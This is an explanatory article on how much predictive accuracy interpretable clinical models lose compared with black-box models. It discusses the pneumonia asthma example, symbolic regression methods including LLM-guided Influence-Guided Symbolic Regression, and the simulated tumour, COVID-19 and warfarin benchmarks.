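# Measuring the accuracy cost of interpretable models in clinical prediction

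## What is being compared, and why the answer is disputed

A clinical prediction model uses facts about a patient, such as age, blood pressure and laboratory results, to estimate something the clinician does not yet know. The estimate may be a probability (that a patient with pneumonia will die) or a quantity (the concentration of a drug in the blood some hours after a dose). Hospitals use such estimates to decide whom to admit, whom to watch closely and how much of a drug to give. Researchers build the models from the records of earlier patients whose outcomes they know, and the same records can yield many kinds of model, from those short enough for a doctor to read to those with thousands or millions of parts. The dispute is over how much predictive accuracy, if any, doctors give up by insisting on a readable one.

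### Readable models, black boxes and explanations

A white-box (or transparent) model has a calculation that a person can read and follow in full. The most familiar example is a points score, in which the physician adds a point for each risk factor and looks up the total in a table of risks. Small decision trees, lists of if-then rules and short equations also qualify. Some of these equations come from symbolic regression, a computer search for both the form of a formula and its constants.

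Interpretability has no single test. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, a strong advocate of interpretable models, describes them in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) as models whose form the designer constrains so that they are useful to someone or respect what experts know about the domain. For instance, a designer might force the predicted risk to rise whenever a certain measurement rises. For tables of patient data, the usual constraint is a small number of terms, since people can hold only about seven items in mind at once.

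A black-box model is one whose calculation is too large or tangled to follow directly. Examples are neural networks, which pass the inputs through many layers of weighted sums, and ensembles that combine hundreds of decision trees. Rudin also counts simple models that companies keep secret as black boxes, but secrecy does not affect how well a model predicts, so accuracy comparisons concern only the complicated models.

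Post-hoc explanation keeps the black-box model and, after training, uses a separate method to produce an approximate account of its output. Two widely used methods, SHAP and LIME, estimate how much each input contributed to the prediction for one patient. Rudin's objection to them is partly logical. An explanation that matched the black box everywhere would itself be an interpretable model, so the black box would be unnecessary. Any other explanation is wrong for some inputs, and the user cannot tell which. An explanation may also match the outputs for the wrong reasons. Rudin gives the example of a model that predicts rearrest from age and criminal history. Both are correlated with race in the data she discusses, so an explanation that mentions race could closely reproduce the predictions even though the model never uses race.

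*The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI* (Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, 2023) uses a breast scan to illustrate a further difficulty in medicine. A method can highlight the features that led a model to classify the patient as high-risk, but this gives a physician who disagrees with the classification little reason to accept it.

### The pneumonia model

The standard example of what a readable model can reveal comes from pneumonia. In 2015 Caruana, Lou and colleagues, in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, looked back at a large project of the mid-1990s that tried to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest as outpatients. Neural networks predicted best. On one dataset they reached an AUROC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a weighted sum of the patient's features turned into a probability. (AUROC is the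 chance that the model gives a randomly chosen patient who died a higher risk than one who survived; guessing scores 0.5.)

Another method in the project was less accurate but produced written rules that anyone could read. One rule linked asthma to a *lower* risk of dying from pneumonia. The pattern in the data was real, because hospitals had sent asthmatic patients straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. A hospital that used the rule to decide on admission would have sent home the patients who most needed to be admitted.

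The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the same pattern, and they knew several ways to correct it. But they worried about patterns they did not know about. For example, pregnant women might also have received aggressive care, and the networks might have rated them as low-risk too. The researchers chose logistic regression for use on patients, despite its lower accuracy, because they could find the weight on asthma and change it by hand.

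Caruana and colleagues then returned to one of the old datasets, with 14,199 patients, 46 features and a death rate of 10.86%, and fitted a newer kind of white-box model, a generalized additive model with pairwise interactions:

log(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Here p is the probability of death and β₀ is a baseline. Each fⱼ is a curve for one feature, with a shape learned from the data, and each fᵢⱼ covers a pair of features. Readers see the curves as graphs and the pair terms as heat maps. The pneumonia model has 56 such terms, 46 for single features and ten for pairs. The model adds a patient's values from these plots to the baseline to get the log-odds of death, so a contribution of +1 multiplies the odds by about 2.7.

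The asthma graph again showed a lower risk. A doctor can delete the asthma term or redraw its graph. The graphs also showed lower risks for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain. Researchers on the 1990s project had not noticed these patterns, which may have the same cause.

No accuracy figure would have exposed the problem, because the patients in the test data had received the same intensive care as those in the training data. If anything, the asthma term makes the predictions better. In slides for a talk, Caruana (2022) calls the unrepaired model correct for actuarial use, because an insurer wants to know who dies under the care that hospitals give. The model needs repair before it guides treatment.

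### The accuracy cost of transparency

The accuracy cost of transparency is the predictive performance lost by using the best white-box model instead of the best black-box model, on the same data and metric. If higher scores are better, as with AUROC, it is the black-box model's score minus the white-box model's. If the metric is an error, it is the white-box model's error minus the black-box model's. A positive value means the white-box model predicts worse, and a negative value means it predicts better.

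Caruana and colleagues report AUROC on the pneumonia data and on a much larger task, predicting which of a hospital's patients would be readmitted within 30 days.

| Model | Kind | Pneumonia death | Readmission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | white-box | 0.8432 | 0.7523 |
| Additive model | white-box | 0.8542 | 0.7795 |
| Additive model with pairs | white-box | 0.8576 | 0.7833 |
| Random forest | black-box | 0.8460 | 0.7671 |
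| LogitBoost | black-box | 0.8493 | 0.7835 |

The accuracy cost is 0.8493 − 0.8576 = −0.0083 for pneumonia and 0.0002 for readmission. If logistic regression had been the only white-box candidate, the cost would have been 0.0061 for pneumonia and 0.0312 for readmission.

The choice of black boxes matters as much. The table omits the neural network of the 1990s, which Caruana and colleagues say beat logistic regression on this dataset by about 0.02. That would put it at roughly 0.86, level with the best additive model. The negative cost for pneumonia was therefore measured only against two tree-based methods. The readmission model has 4,456 terms, more graphs than anyone would read, so a strict reader could refuse to call it a white-box model. Caruana and colleagues instead sort the terms for one patient at a time and show those that add most to the risk.

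The accuracy cost of an interpretable model can be positive on one dataset and negative on another, even within one study. Saveliev, Holt and colleagues (2026), in *Influence-Guided Symbolic Regression*, tested a method in which a large language model proposes the terms of an equation. They compared its equations with neural networks and boosted trees on six biomedical datasets, using mean squared error (the average squared difference between prediction and truth). On simulated lung tumours without treatment, the equations had an error of 0.000056 and the best black box had 0.00133, so the cost was negative. On a genomic dataset with 263 features, the equations had an error of 0.0111 and the best black box had 0.00724, so the cost was clearly positive. The result can also depend on the metric, since a model may rank patients well and still have poor calibration (agreement between predicted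 risks and observed frequencies) or little net benefit for decisions.

### Training, validation and test data

A very flexible model can overfit, which means it reproduces the records it was built from almost perfectly, including their chance patterns, but predicts poorly for new patients. Caruana and colleagues suspect mild overfitting in their own age curve, where the risk of death appears to drop after age 100. Very few of their patients were that old.

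Overfitting is also why the accuracy cost can be negative. A flexible model can usually reproduce a simple one, so with unlimited data it should predict at least as well. With a few thousand patients, the flexible model fits some of the noise, and a well-chosen simple model can be more accurate.

To guard against this, researchers divide the data. They fit the model's constants on the training data, use the validation data to choose between versions of the model (for example, how many terms to keep or when to stop the search), and calculate the reported score on test data held back until the end. The pneumonia study used 9,847 patients for training and 4,352 for testing. Caruana and colleagues chose the number of interaction pairs by cross-validation, which splits the training data into parts and uses each part in turn as validation data. For readmission, they trained on patients from 2011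 and 2012 and tested on patients from 2013, which is closer to how a hospital would use the model.

Saveliev and colleagues use the validation data more heavily. Their program fits an equation's weights on the training data, measures how much deleting each term raises the validation error, and keeps the six terms whose deletion raises it most. It also uses the validation error to guide its search for the next equation. After hundreds of such choices, the equations may be slightly overfitted to the validation patients, so the test error is the one to compare.

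Results also vary by chance because many methods make random choices. A neural network starts from random weights, a random forest draws random samples of patients, and a language model's proposals vary from run to run. The seed is the number that fixes these choices for one run, and it can change the result substantially. Saveliev and colleagues ran their method with 25 seeds on simulated lung cancer treated with chemotherapy and radiotherapy. The validation error was below 0.001 in 12 runs and about 0.023 in the other 13, because the equations from those 13 runs only approximated the term for tumour growth. A single run could have given either figure, so they average the test error over all 25 seeds and give a confidence interval.

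### Three positions

Many researchers believe that accuracy and transparency must be traded against each other. In *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, an account of a US Department of Defense research programme, Gunning and Aha describe an apparent "inherent tension" between the two. They illustrate it with a graph that has deep learning at one end and decision trees at the other, but they call the graph notional, and it plots no measurements. The statistician Leo Breiman, who invented the random forest, took the same view in 2001. It is still current in medicine, where Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Medical Heuristic Learning*, call the trade-off "persistent", even though their own rule-based method performs about as well as strong black-box models on medical data.

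The view that interpretable models are less accurate than black boxes assumes that outcomes depend on curved relationships and interactions that interpretable models cannot express, and that the available records contain enough patients for a black box to learn them. Both premises are empirical and can hold for one disease but fail for another. The first also depends on which models count as interpretable. A linear model has to raise the risk by the same amount for every year of age, while an additive model can keep it flat until 50 and then increase it. Rudin (2025) suggests in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* that Breiman saw a trade-off because his simple models were linear models and trees built by a 1984 algorithm, which chooses splits by rules of thumb without optimising the whole tree.

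Rudin argues that interpretable models often lose no accuracy when the data are structured, meaning a table whose columns have a natural meaning, such as age or heart rate. She uses the term Rashomon set for all the models whose accuracy is within a small margin of the best. When outcomes are noisy, so that one of two patients with identical records dies and the other lives, no model can predict very well, complicated models generalise poorly, and many different models are about equally good. If simple functions can also approximate complicated ones, this large Rashomon set probably contains a simple model. Rudin does not extend the argument to problems with little noise, such as recognising a chair in a photograph, and complex neural networks are far ahead in vision and language.

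How noisy a given clinical outcome is, and how well simple functions fit it, are empirical questions. A large set of models probably contains a readable one, but this isn't certain, and it may be hard to find because searching for the best small model is computationally difficult. The evidence from tabular data still favours her position. *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-Off* (Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues, 2026) compared seven kinds of additive model with seven common machine learning methods on 20 tabular datasets, in 68,500 runs, and found no strict trade-off. Interpretable models could still be less accurate on any single dataset, and the study covered tabular data generally, without focusing on patients.

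Rudin also distrusts many published comparisons. She argues that journals and conferences reward gaps between methods, so researchers tune their own method carefully and its rivals carelessly. She aims this at papers that promote black boxes, but it applies equally to a paper that introduces a new white-box method, such as that of Saveliev and colleagues. Another of her points would make any fixed benchmark unfair to readable models, because it leaves out the gains from using them to improve the data. When she worked on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% on a static dataset, and the larger gains came from reading the models to find and correct errors in the data.

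Hatherley and colleagues, who are philosophers, defend interpretable models even when they are less accurate. They are responding to ethicists who regard a blanket preference for simpler models as a "lethal prejudice" because less accurate predictions harm patients, and who note that doctors prescribed aspirin for decades without knowing how it worked. Hatherley and colleagues reply that a prediction helps a patient only through what a clinician does with it, and clinicians may refuse to use a system they cannot understand. People often reject an algorithm's advice even after seeing it perform well, and they do so more readily when they are experts or find the algorithm opaque. A less accurate model that doctors use sensibly could therefore save more lives than a more accurate one they ignore.

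One premise is a value judgement, that patients' health matters more than accuracy for its own sake, and hardly anyone in the debate would deny it. The other premises are empirical claims that clinicians prefer readable models, that opacity makes them use good advice badly, and that this effect is large enough to outweigh the lost accuracy. Hatherley and colleagues support the first two empirical claims with interviews with medical practitioners and research on how people respond to algorithms. They have no direct evidence for the third and claim only that it may hold in some cases. A readable model could also lead to worse decisions, if a doctor sees in it that asthma lowers the risk and takes that for a medical fact. Benchmarks of predictive accuracy cannot settle the question, which would require a trial where some clinicians use the black box, others use the readable model, and researchers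 compare patient outcomes.

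## Choosing the transparent and the opaque models

How much accuracy an interpretable model loses depends on which models the researchers compare. Saveliev and colleagues compared eleven white-box methods, including their own, with four black boxes. All eleven produce equations. The main comparison includes no points score, decision tree or additive model, although an additive model was the best white-box model in the pneumonia study.

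### Methods that search for an equation

Many medical quantities change over time, and for these the equation describes a rate of change. For a tumour of volume V, researchers want a formula that gives dV/dt, the growth in cubic centimetres per day, from the current volume and treatment.

SINDy (Sparse Identification of Nonlinear Dynamics) starts from a library of candidate terms written by the researcher, such as V, V² and V multiplied by the drug concentration. It fits a weight to every term by least squares, minimising the squared error. It then sets the small weights to zero and refits the others, repeating until the set of remaining terms stops changing. The result is a short weighted sum of those terms.

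SINDy cannot find a term that is missing from its library. In the main comparison, Saveliev and colleagues gave it only polynomials, but their simulated tumours follow a growth law containing V ln V. When they added logarithms, square roots and other functions, SINDy's error on untreated tumours fell from 335 to 3.74. Most of SINDy's apparent weakness on that dataset came from the choice of library.

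Genetic programming needs no fixed library. It stores each formula as a tree, with an operation at every branching point and a variable or constant at every tip. The program scores random formulas on the data, then makes new ones from the best by swapping branches between two formulas or replacing a branch at random. GPLearn, a simple version, ran with 1,000 formulas for 30 generations in the benchmark. PySR, a faster one, evolves several populations side by side, keeps the most accurate formula of each size, and picks one from that list. Ziaei Bideh and Gryak (2026), in *LLM-ODE*, point out that genetic programming explores inefficiently, partly because it keeps testing mathematically identical formulas, such as V + V and 2V.

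A language model can make better guesses because its training text includes much published science. The simplest approach, which Saveliev and colleagues call ZeroShot, asks the model for a complete equation with all its constants. ZeroOptim keeps the form of that equation but fits the weights to the data. ICL repeats the process for 30 rounds, giving the model the overall error each time. Other methods combine the language model with an evolutionary search. LLM-SR writes formulas as short Python programs, and LaSR steers genetic programming with a growing list of ideas written in words, such as "exponential decay". ICSR gives the model its earlier formulas with a score for each. Ziaei Bideh and Gryak replace the random changes of genetic programming with a prompt that lists eight earlier formulas from worst to best and asks for three better ones. The model writes a placeholder for every constant,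 and a separate optimiser fills in the values.

These methods can succeed by reproducing a published equation from memory instead of finding one in the data. Ziaei Bideh and Gryak therefore remove the variable names from their prompts. Saveliev and colleagues include the names, units and typical ranges, and identify the drug as vinblastine. Their example prompt for the tumour data opens with the title of the 2017 paper that the simulator comes from. A hospital would want its model to use published knowledge. But the black boxes in the benchmark don't receive this information, so part of any advantage the equations have on simulated tumours may come from the prompt.

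### Points scores, small trees and additive models

Doctors already use points scores such as CURB-65 for pneumonia, which gives one point each for confusion, high blood urea, fast breathing, low blood pressure and age 65 or over. The usual way to build such a score is to fit a logistic regression, divide its weights by a common factor and round them to whole numbers. Rounding can reduce accuracy, so newer methods search directly for the best whole-number weights.

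A standard decision tree is built from the top down. The algorithm tries every cut point of every variable, chooses the split that best separates the outcomes, and repeats this within each branch until it reaches a size limit. A tree with three levels of questions can make at most eight different predictions, one for each end point.

The explainable boosting machine is a widely used implementation of the pneumonia study's additive model with pairs. It learns its curves by boosting, which starts with flat curves and adds many small corrections. The algorithm takes one feature, fits a very small tree to the remaining errors, adds a fraction of that tree to the feature's curve, and moves on to the next feature. It cycles through the features thousands of times, then looks for pairs that explain some of the remaining error. Each tree fitted before the search for pairs uses only one feature, so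 all the trees for age add up to a single graph of age against risk.

### Black boxes

XGBoost also adds up small trees, each fitted to the errors of the ones before it, but its trees can combine many features, so their sum can't be split into one graph per feature. Saveliev and colleagues used the default settings, which build 100 trees with up to six levels each, or up to 6,400 end points in total. Each tree predicts a constant value at every end point, so the model approximates a smooth curve with a series of steps.

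A recurrent neural network reads a patient's measurements in order. At each step, it combines the new measurement with its hidden state, a list of numbers carried forward from earlier steps. A Transformer processes the whole sequence together and calculates how much weight to give each measurement in its prediction, which makes it easier to connect events far apart in time.

DyNODE is a neural differential equation. Its network predicts the rate of change from the current state and treatment, and a numerical solver adds up the changes over time. SINDy predicts the rate of change from the same inputs with a formula, so comparing the two comes close to comparing a formula with a network in the same role.

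### Hybrid models

A hybrid model adds a neural network to a readable equation:

rate of change = equation(state, treatment) + network(state, treatment)

A hybrid model combines an equation, which contains what researchers know about the disease or drug, with a neural network that models what the equation leaves out. Experts used to design these models by hand, but *Automatically Learning Hybrid Digital Twins of Dynamical Systems* (Holt, Liu and van der Schaar, 2024) automates the design. A language model writes the hybrid as a Python program, with a separate component for each quantity that changes over time. Gradient descent fits the equation's constants and the network's weights on the training data. The method then measures the validation error of each component, a second language-model agent suggests improvements, and the best few models go into the next round.

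Holt and colleagues expect hybrids to need less data than a pure network and to perform better under conditions outside the training data, because the equation still holds there. A hybrid should also be easier to update. If a virus mutates, researchers can change a few constants in the equation without retraining everything.

Fitting a hybrid model minimises only the total error, so the network can account for part of an effect that the equation was supposed to describe. The equation's constant for the drug's effect may then be wrong even though the model predicts well. A reader can follow the equation but not the whole calculation, so a hybrid does not count as a white-box model. A study that classed hybrids as white-box models would understate the accuracy lost through transparency.

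### Influence-Guided Symbolic Regression, step by step

The method that Saveliev and colleagues introduce, Influence-Guided Symbolic Regression (IGSR), produces equations of the form

f(x) = w₁ψ₁(x) + w₂ψ₂(x) + … + w₆ψ₆(x)

Each ψ is a term, which may be any expression in the input variables, and each w is the weight of its term. The language model proposes the terms but does not set the weights or, in the default version, select which terms stay.

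The prompt contains the problem description, the current terms, the best equation so far, a preview of the data and a history of which terms were kept or dropped in earlier rounds. The language model proposes about ten terms in the first round and five in each later one. The program adds these to the current terms and fits all the weights by least squares on the training data.

It then scores every term on the validation data. The score of term j, which the paper calls its influence, is the rise in mean squared error when the program sets that term's weight to zero and leaves the other weights alone:

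Δⱼ = MSE(without term j) − MSE(with all terms)

A large score means the equation depends heavily on the term. The score can be slightly negative if the equation predicts the validation data better without the term. The program keeps the six terms with the highest scores, drops the rest and fits the weights again. If the model predicts several quantities, a term's score is its highest score for any of them.

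### One pruning step

The paper gives an example from the tumour data with ten candidate terms. The model predicts the rates of change of the tumour volume V and the drug concentration C, and R is the radiotherapy dose. The table shows what the default rule does with the terms. The score for V × C comes from a companion example with slightly different candidates, where the other volume terms score within 3% of their scores in the table.

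| Term | Weight in dV/dt | Score for dV/dt | Score for dC/dt | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V × C | −0.0280 | about 640 | 0 | keep |
| V × R | −0.0478 | 197.2 | 0 | keep |
| √V | 1.199 | 110.0 | 0 | keep |
| ln(V + 1) | −1.205 | 17.4 | 0 | keep |
| drug dose | 0.0012 | 0.00001 | 10.8 | keep |
| C | −0.0036 | 0.0004 | 6.6 | keep |
| V | 0.0093 | 2.8 | 0 | drop |
| V × drug dose | −0.00001 | 0.00009 | 0 | drop |
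| drug dose × R | −0.0008 | 0.00002 | 0 | drop |
| R | 0.0021 | 0 | 0 | drop |

The score of 10.8 for the drug dose can be checked by hand. The simulator gives either no drug or a dose of 5, and the dose has a weight of 1 in the equation for dC/dt. Deleting the dose term therefore causes a squared error of 25 on treatment days and 0 on other days. An average of 10.8 means patients received the drug on about 43% of days.

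The most important term, V × C, has a weight of only −0.028 because V can exceed 1,000. A method that deletes small weights, such as SINDy, could easily remove this term unless the researcher rescaled the variables first. IGSR avoids this problem by scoring each term by its effect on the error.

IGSR's rule has a similar weakness, though, because it compares scores for quantities in different units. If the researchers had expressed tumour growth in cubic millimetres per day, every score in the dV/dt column would be a million times larger. V would then rank above the drug dose, which would fall out of the top six, and the equation for drug concentration would no longer include the dose.

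The step also drops V, which is a correct term. The simulator's growth law combines V and V ln V, but the language model had not proposed V ln V. The least-squares fit used √V and ln(V + 1) to approximate the curve instead, so V contributed little. The weights of √V and ln(V + 1), 1.199 and −1.205, largely offset each other, so deleting either term alone makes the fit much worse. Refitting the other weights after each deletion would give a fairer score. Saveliev and colleagues tried this on all six datasets with 15 seeds and found no significant difference in test error, while a full refit for every term took up to about three and a half times as long. They also added near-copies of some correct terms, with correlations as high as 0.999, and still recovered all six components of the equation in every run using the default score.

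In a variant called IGSR-Agent, a second language model is given the scores and selects which terms to keep. The paper's example output includes radiotherapy dose alone as one of the six terms, after describing its score as small. The variant's errors are still close to those of the default version on the six datasets.

### Repeating the step in a tree search

A single chain of such steps can get stuck, for example by improving a formula with √V when it should start again with V ln V. IGSR therefore arranges its equations in a tree. Each node is an equation, and its children are the results of different pruning steps that start from it. To choose which equation to develop next, the search gives each child i the value

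Q(i) + √2 × √(ln N(parent) / N(i))

Q(i) is the average reward, where the reward is the negative of the validation error, and N counts visits. The second part is larger for rarely tried equations. If the parent has ten visits, a child with one visit gets a bonus of 2.1 and a child with five visits gets about 1.0. The search runs for up to 30 rounds, with up to five new equations in each, and returns the equation with the lowest validation error.

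The reward depends on the units of the data, but the bonus does not. On the COVID-19 data, good equations have errors below a millionth, so the bonus almost entirely determines the choice among them, and the search is spread nearly evenly. On the tumour data, a poor equation can have an error of several hundred, and the search avoids it.

In one example run on tumours with both treatments, the first equation contained √V and had an error of 0.127. At the ninth node, the search had replaced √V with V ln V:

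dV/dt = 0.1389 V − 0.028 V C − 0.04776 V R − 0.01453 V ln V

dC/dt = −0.5 C + drug dose

The remaining error was about 10⁻²⁶, which is only computer rounding. A second run reached the same equations at node 36.

Saveliev and colleagues tested the two main parts of the method by removing them. The normalised error on this dataset was 0.0008 for the full method, 0.29 without the term scores, 0.63 without the tree search and 4.85 without both. Both parts seem to help, but the confidence intervals for removing just one are wider than the averages, which suggests that a few bad runs cause most of the increase.

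IGSR is also limited in what it can find because it fits the weight in front of a term but not the constants inside it. For the formula 1/(0.123 + x²), the language model would have to guess 0.123, and the standard method never found the formula in 25 runs. An extended version that tunes inner constants found it in 10. The researchers also altered the tumour simulator in five ways to create equations that the language model was unlikely to know. The error was below 0.2 for three of them but about 52 for the two that added a sine or cosine wave, probably because the wave's frequency is an inner constant.

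### Limits on the size of an equation

Without a limit, a search for accurate equations tends to produce long ones. Saveliev and colleagues intended their limits to be comparable, but the limits apply to different quantities.

| Method | What the setting controls | Value |
|---|---|---|
| IGSR | terms in the sum | 6 |
| ZeroShot, ZeroOptim, ICL | terms, by request in the prompt | 6 |
| LLM-SR | fitted constants | 8 |
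| LaSR, ICSR | size of the whole formula | 30 |
| GPLearn | penalty for each added node | 1.0 |

The size of a formula usually means the number of nodes in its tree, which is also how Ziaei Bideh and Gryak define complexity. Each variable, constant and operation is one node, so 2x + 1 has five: 2, x, 1, the multiplication and the addition. The equation for dV/dt above has four terms, four constants and 22 nodes, so it would satisfy every limit in the table.

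Other equations would pass one limit and fail another. A term in IGSR can be any expression, so six terms can contain far more than 30 nodes. In one genomic equation that IGSR produced, a single term is the sum of six indicators of the DNA sequence. LLM-SR's limit doesn't restrict variables or operations, so a formula with eight constants can be very long. IGSR's limit is tighter in another respect, because the same six terms must describe all the outcomes. For methods that handle only one outcome at a time, the researchers fitted a separate equation, with its own limit, to each outcome.

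GPLearn has no fixed limit on formula length. Its penalty adds 1.0 to a formula's error for each node, so it favours a longer formula only if every extra node reduces the error by more than 1.0. That can happen with tumour volumes, where errors can run into the hundreds. On the COVID-19 data, the errors are so small that no extra node can reduce them by that much, so GPLearn favours the shortest formulas however badly they fit. In a separate test on the tumour data with both treatments, Saveliev and colleagues reduced the penalty to 0.01, and GPLearn's error was 28.5 instead of the 46.8 in the main comparison. That is still a poor result, but part of GPLearn's error came from the researchers' choice of penalty.

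Ziaei Bideh and Gryak keep a Pareto front, the set of equations that no other equation beats on both size and error, instead of setting a single size cap. They then choose the equation where added complexity brings the largest improvement per node. For example, if going from 10 to 12 nodes cuts the error by 8 and going from 12 to 20 nodes cuts it by another 4, the gains are 4 and 0.5 per node, so they would choose the 12-node equation. Researchers could also publish the whole front, so that readers could see how much accuracy they would lose at whatever size they consider readable.

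### Whether the result is readable

The hardest case in the benchmark is the genomic dataset, which has 263 features and is used to predict where an enzyme pauses as it copies DNA into RNA. IGSR produces an equation short enough to print, and every input has a meaning. But Saveliev and colleagues print and interpret equations from runs with a limit of 15 terms and a stronger language model, while the equations in the accuracy comparison have six terms. The evidence that biologists can learn from the equations therefore comes from different models than the error measurements.

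The longer equations take some work to read. In the first one, a T just after the pause site adds 0.0735 to the predicted score through one term and subtracts 0.0291 through another, for a net contribution of 0.0444. A reader who looked only at the term for that T would overestimate its contribution by two thirds. The researchers drew SHAP plots of the terms, as others do for black boxes, to show which ones mattered most.

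Their best evidence that the equations are readable comes from how people used them. A biologist reviewed one and recognised several known influences on pausing, along with some new ones to test. In a later equation, the terms for DNA methylation, a chemical mark on DNA, had a negative effect overall, which suggested that methylation reduces pausing. The team tested this by treating human cancer cells with a drug that removes methylation, and pausing increased. Specialists could therefore get a useful hypothesis from a model with 263 possible inputs. SHAP plots of a black box might have suggested the same hypothesis, but the study did not compare the two approaches.

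Even a short equation that fits perfectly can mislead. In the tumour run described above, a later equation had 0.02388 V R² in place of 0.04776 V R and fitted equally well. The simulator gives radiotherapy doses of either 0 or 2 gray, and at 2 gray both terms equal 0.0955 V, so the data cannot distinguish them, although they differ at every other dose. A doctor who trusted the R² version would expect half of the 2-gray dose to have a quarter of the effect, but in the simulator it would have 46%. Repeated runs can reveal some of this uncertainty. Across 25 seeds on this dataset, 86 of the 300 pairs of runs chose identical sets of terms, and the most frequent terms were all correct.

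The additive pneumonia model has 56 graphs and heat maps, too many to hold in mind at once. A doctor can still check them one at a time, because the effect of age does not depend on blood pressure unless a heat map covers that pair. Checking them this way can find errors like the one about asthma. But working out a patient's risk at the bedside takes a computer or a long sum, whereas anyone can add up a CURB-65 score. Whether the model is readable therefore depends on whether the reader wants to check it for errors or calculate with it.

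Counts of terms, constants or nodes are easy to compute but measure readability only indirectly. The formula sin(exp(x)) has three nodes and 2x + 1 has five, yet most people would find the second much easier to follow. Researchers could measure readability directly by giving clinicians a model and asking them to predict its output for a new patient or find a planted mistake. Saveliev and colleagues ran no such test, so their limits show that the equations are short, but the argument that people can use them depends on the genomic study.

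## What the lung cancer, COVID-19 and warfarin datasets contain

Saveliev and colleagues ran their comparison on six datasets. Three contain computer-simulated lung tumours, and one contains simulated COVID-19 epidemics. Another contains blood concentrations of warfarin from 32 people who each took one dose, the only real patients in the benchmark. The sixth is the gene-transcription dataset with 263 features.

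Data described as "real-world" may be simulated. Holt and colleagues, who used the same two simulators in 2024, called all six of their datasets "real-world" and included data from an "accurate simulator designed by human experts" in that category.

| Data | Source | Size of one training set | Exact formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lung cancer (three versions) | published tumour equation | 1,000 patients, 60 days each | known |
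| COVID-19 | Covasim, which simulates individual people | 24 populations, 60 days each | no short one |
| Warfarin | blood samples from patients | about 176 measurements | unknown |

### The tumour equation

The lung cancer data come from an equation that Geng, Paganetti and Grassberger (2017), in *Prediction of Treatment Response for Combined Chemo- and Radiation Therapy*, developed to help plan clinical trials. They wanted to predict what share of patients with non-small-cell lung cancer, the commonest kind, would be alive some years after a given treatment. For that they needed a rule for how a tumour grows and shrinks:

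dV/dt = V × [ρ ln(K/V) − δC − (αR + βR²)]

V, C and R are again the tumour volume, the drug concentration and the day's radiotherapy dose (in gray). The other letters are constants. The expression in square brackets is the daily change as a fraction of the current volume, so a value of 0.05 means the tumour grows by 5% a day.

The growth term, ρ ln(K/V), follows the Gompertz law. The constant ρ sets the speed of growth, and K is the volume at which growth stops. As the tumour's volume V approaches K, the logarithm falls towards zero, so a large tumour grows more slowly for its size than a small one, as happens when cells run short of blood and nutrients. Geng and colleagues also tried exponential growth, which has no upper limit. It gave a doubling time of 80 days at every stage of the disease, while published doubling times for late-stage tumours exceed 100 days.

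The chemotherapy term, δC, assumes that a given concentration kills the same fraction of a tumour whatever its size. The radiotherapy term has one part proportional to the dose and another proportional to its square, so the squared part contributes a larger share as the dose rises. Geng and colleagues set α/β to 10 gray, which makes the two parts equal at that dose. At the usual dose of 2 gray, the squared part accounts for one sixth of the effect.

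For example, under the simulator's constants, an untreated tumour of 100 cm³ grows by 7.2% in a day. A drug concentration of 5 mg/m³ kills 14% of the tumour, and 2 gray of radiation kills 9.6%. With both treatments on the same day, the tumour shrinks by 16.4%, to about 84 cm³.

Saveliev and colleagues list a growth rate of 0.00007 per day and a K of 30 cm³, but this example uses different constants. About 97% of their simulated tumours start out larger than 30 cm³, so with the listed K they would shrink without any treatment. The equation that IGSR recovered to within rounding error implies a growth rate of 0.01453 per day and a K of about 14,000 cm³. That is the volume of a sphere 30 cm across, and Geng and colleagues give K as a diameter of 30 cm. Their growth rate varies between patients, with a mean of 0.00007 and a standard deviation of 0.00723, and they allow only positive rates. The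 simulator's 0.01453 is the mean plus two standard deviations, so every simulated tumour grows about as fast as the fastest 5% in the original model.

### How well the equation describes real tumours

Geng and colleagues fitted their equation to survival curves, which show the share of patients still alive each month, rather than to measurements of growing tumours. They assumed that a patient dies when the tumour reaches 13 cm in diameter. They estimated the growth constants from 23,954 patients who had received no surgery, chemotherapy or radiotherapy. With those constants fixed, they estimated the radiotherapy effect from a trial of radiotherapy alone, and then the chemotherapy effect from a trial of chemotherapy followed by radiotherapy.

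The model predicts group survival fairly well. For stage III patients, it predicted that giving both treatments at the same time would raise three-year survival by 6.6 percentage points, and the trial found a gain of 5.3. But Geng and colleagues expect other growth laws of similar shape, such as the logistic, to perform about as well, and they warn against reading K as a size that a tumour could actually reach. A search that recovers the Gompertz law from the simulated data therefore recovers an assumption of the model, which may or may not be how lung tumours grow.

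### The simulated patients

Each of the three versions has 1,000 patients with daily records for 60 days. The first version has no treatment, the second has chemotherapy, and the third has chemotherapy and radiotherapy. Starting tumour volumes are spread evenly between 0 and 1,149 cm³, the volume of a tumour 13 cm wide, so half the patients begin with a tumour more than 10.3 cm wide. In Geng and colleagues' model, the median width for stage IV, the most advanced stage, is 9.7 cm.

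Each day, the simulator randomly assigns treatment with a probability that rises with the tumour's average diameter, from about 27% for a very small tumour to 50% at 6.5 cm and 73% at 13 cm. This imitates doctors who treat larger tumours more aggressively. It also creates confounding, because treated patients tend to have larger tumours and a naive comparison might attribute their size to the treatment. A model can avoid this mistake here because it receives both the current volume and the dose. In the pneumonia data, the corresponding treatment, intensive care, was not among the features.

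The simulated chemotherapy schedule is much heavier than a real one. Patients in the simulation receive vinblastine about 26 times in 60 days. In the trial used to set the chemotherapy constant, patients received vinblastine once a week for five weeks, along with two doses of another drug.

The simulated patients also differ from one another only in starting volume and treatment. Geng and colleagues gave each patient a separate growth rate and sensitivity to treatment. If the benchmark had done the same, or had added measurement error, no single equation could have fitted the data to within rounding error. By contrast, *Model Calibration of Pharmacokinetic-Pharmacodynamic Lung Tumour Dynamics for Anticancer Therapies* used real CT scans of 19 patients from before and after radiotherapy, with a median follow-up of 126 days.

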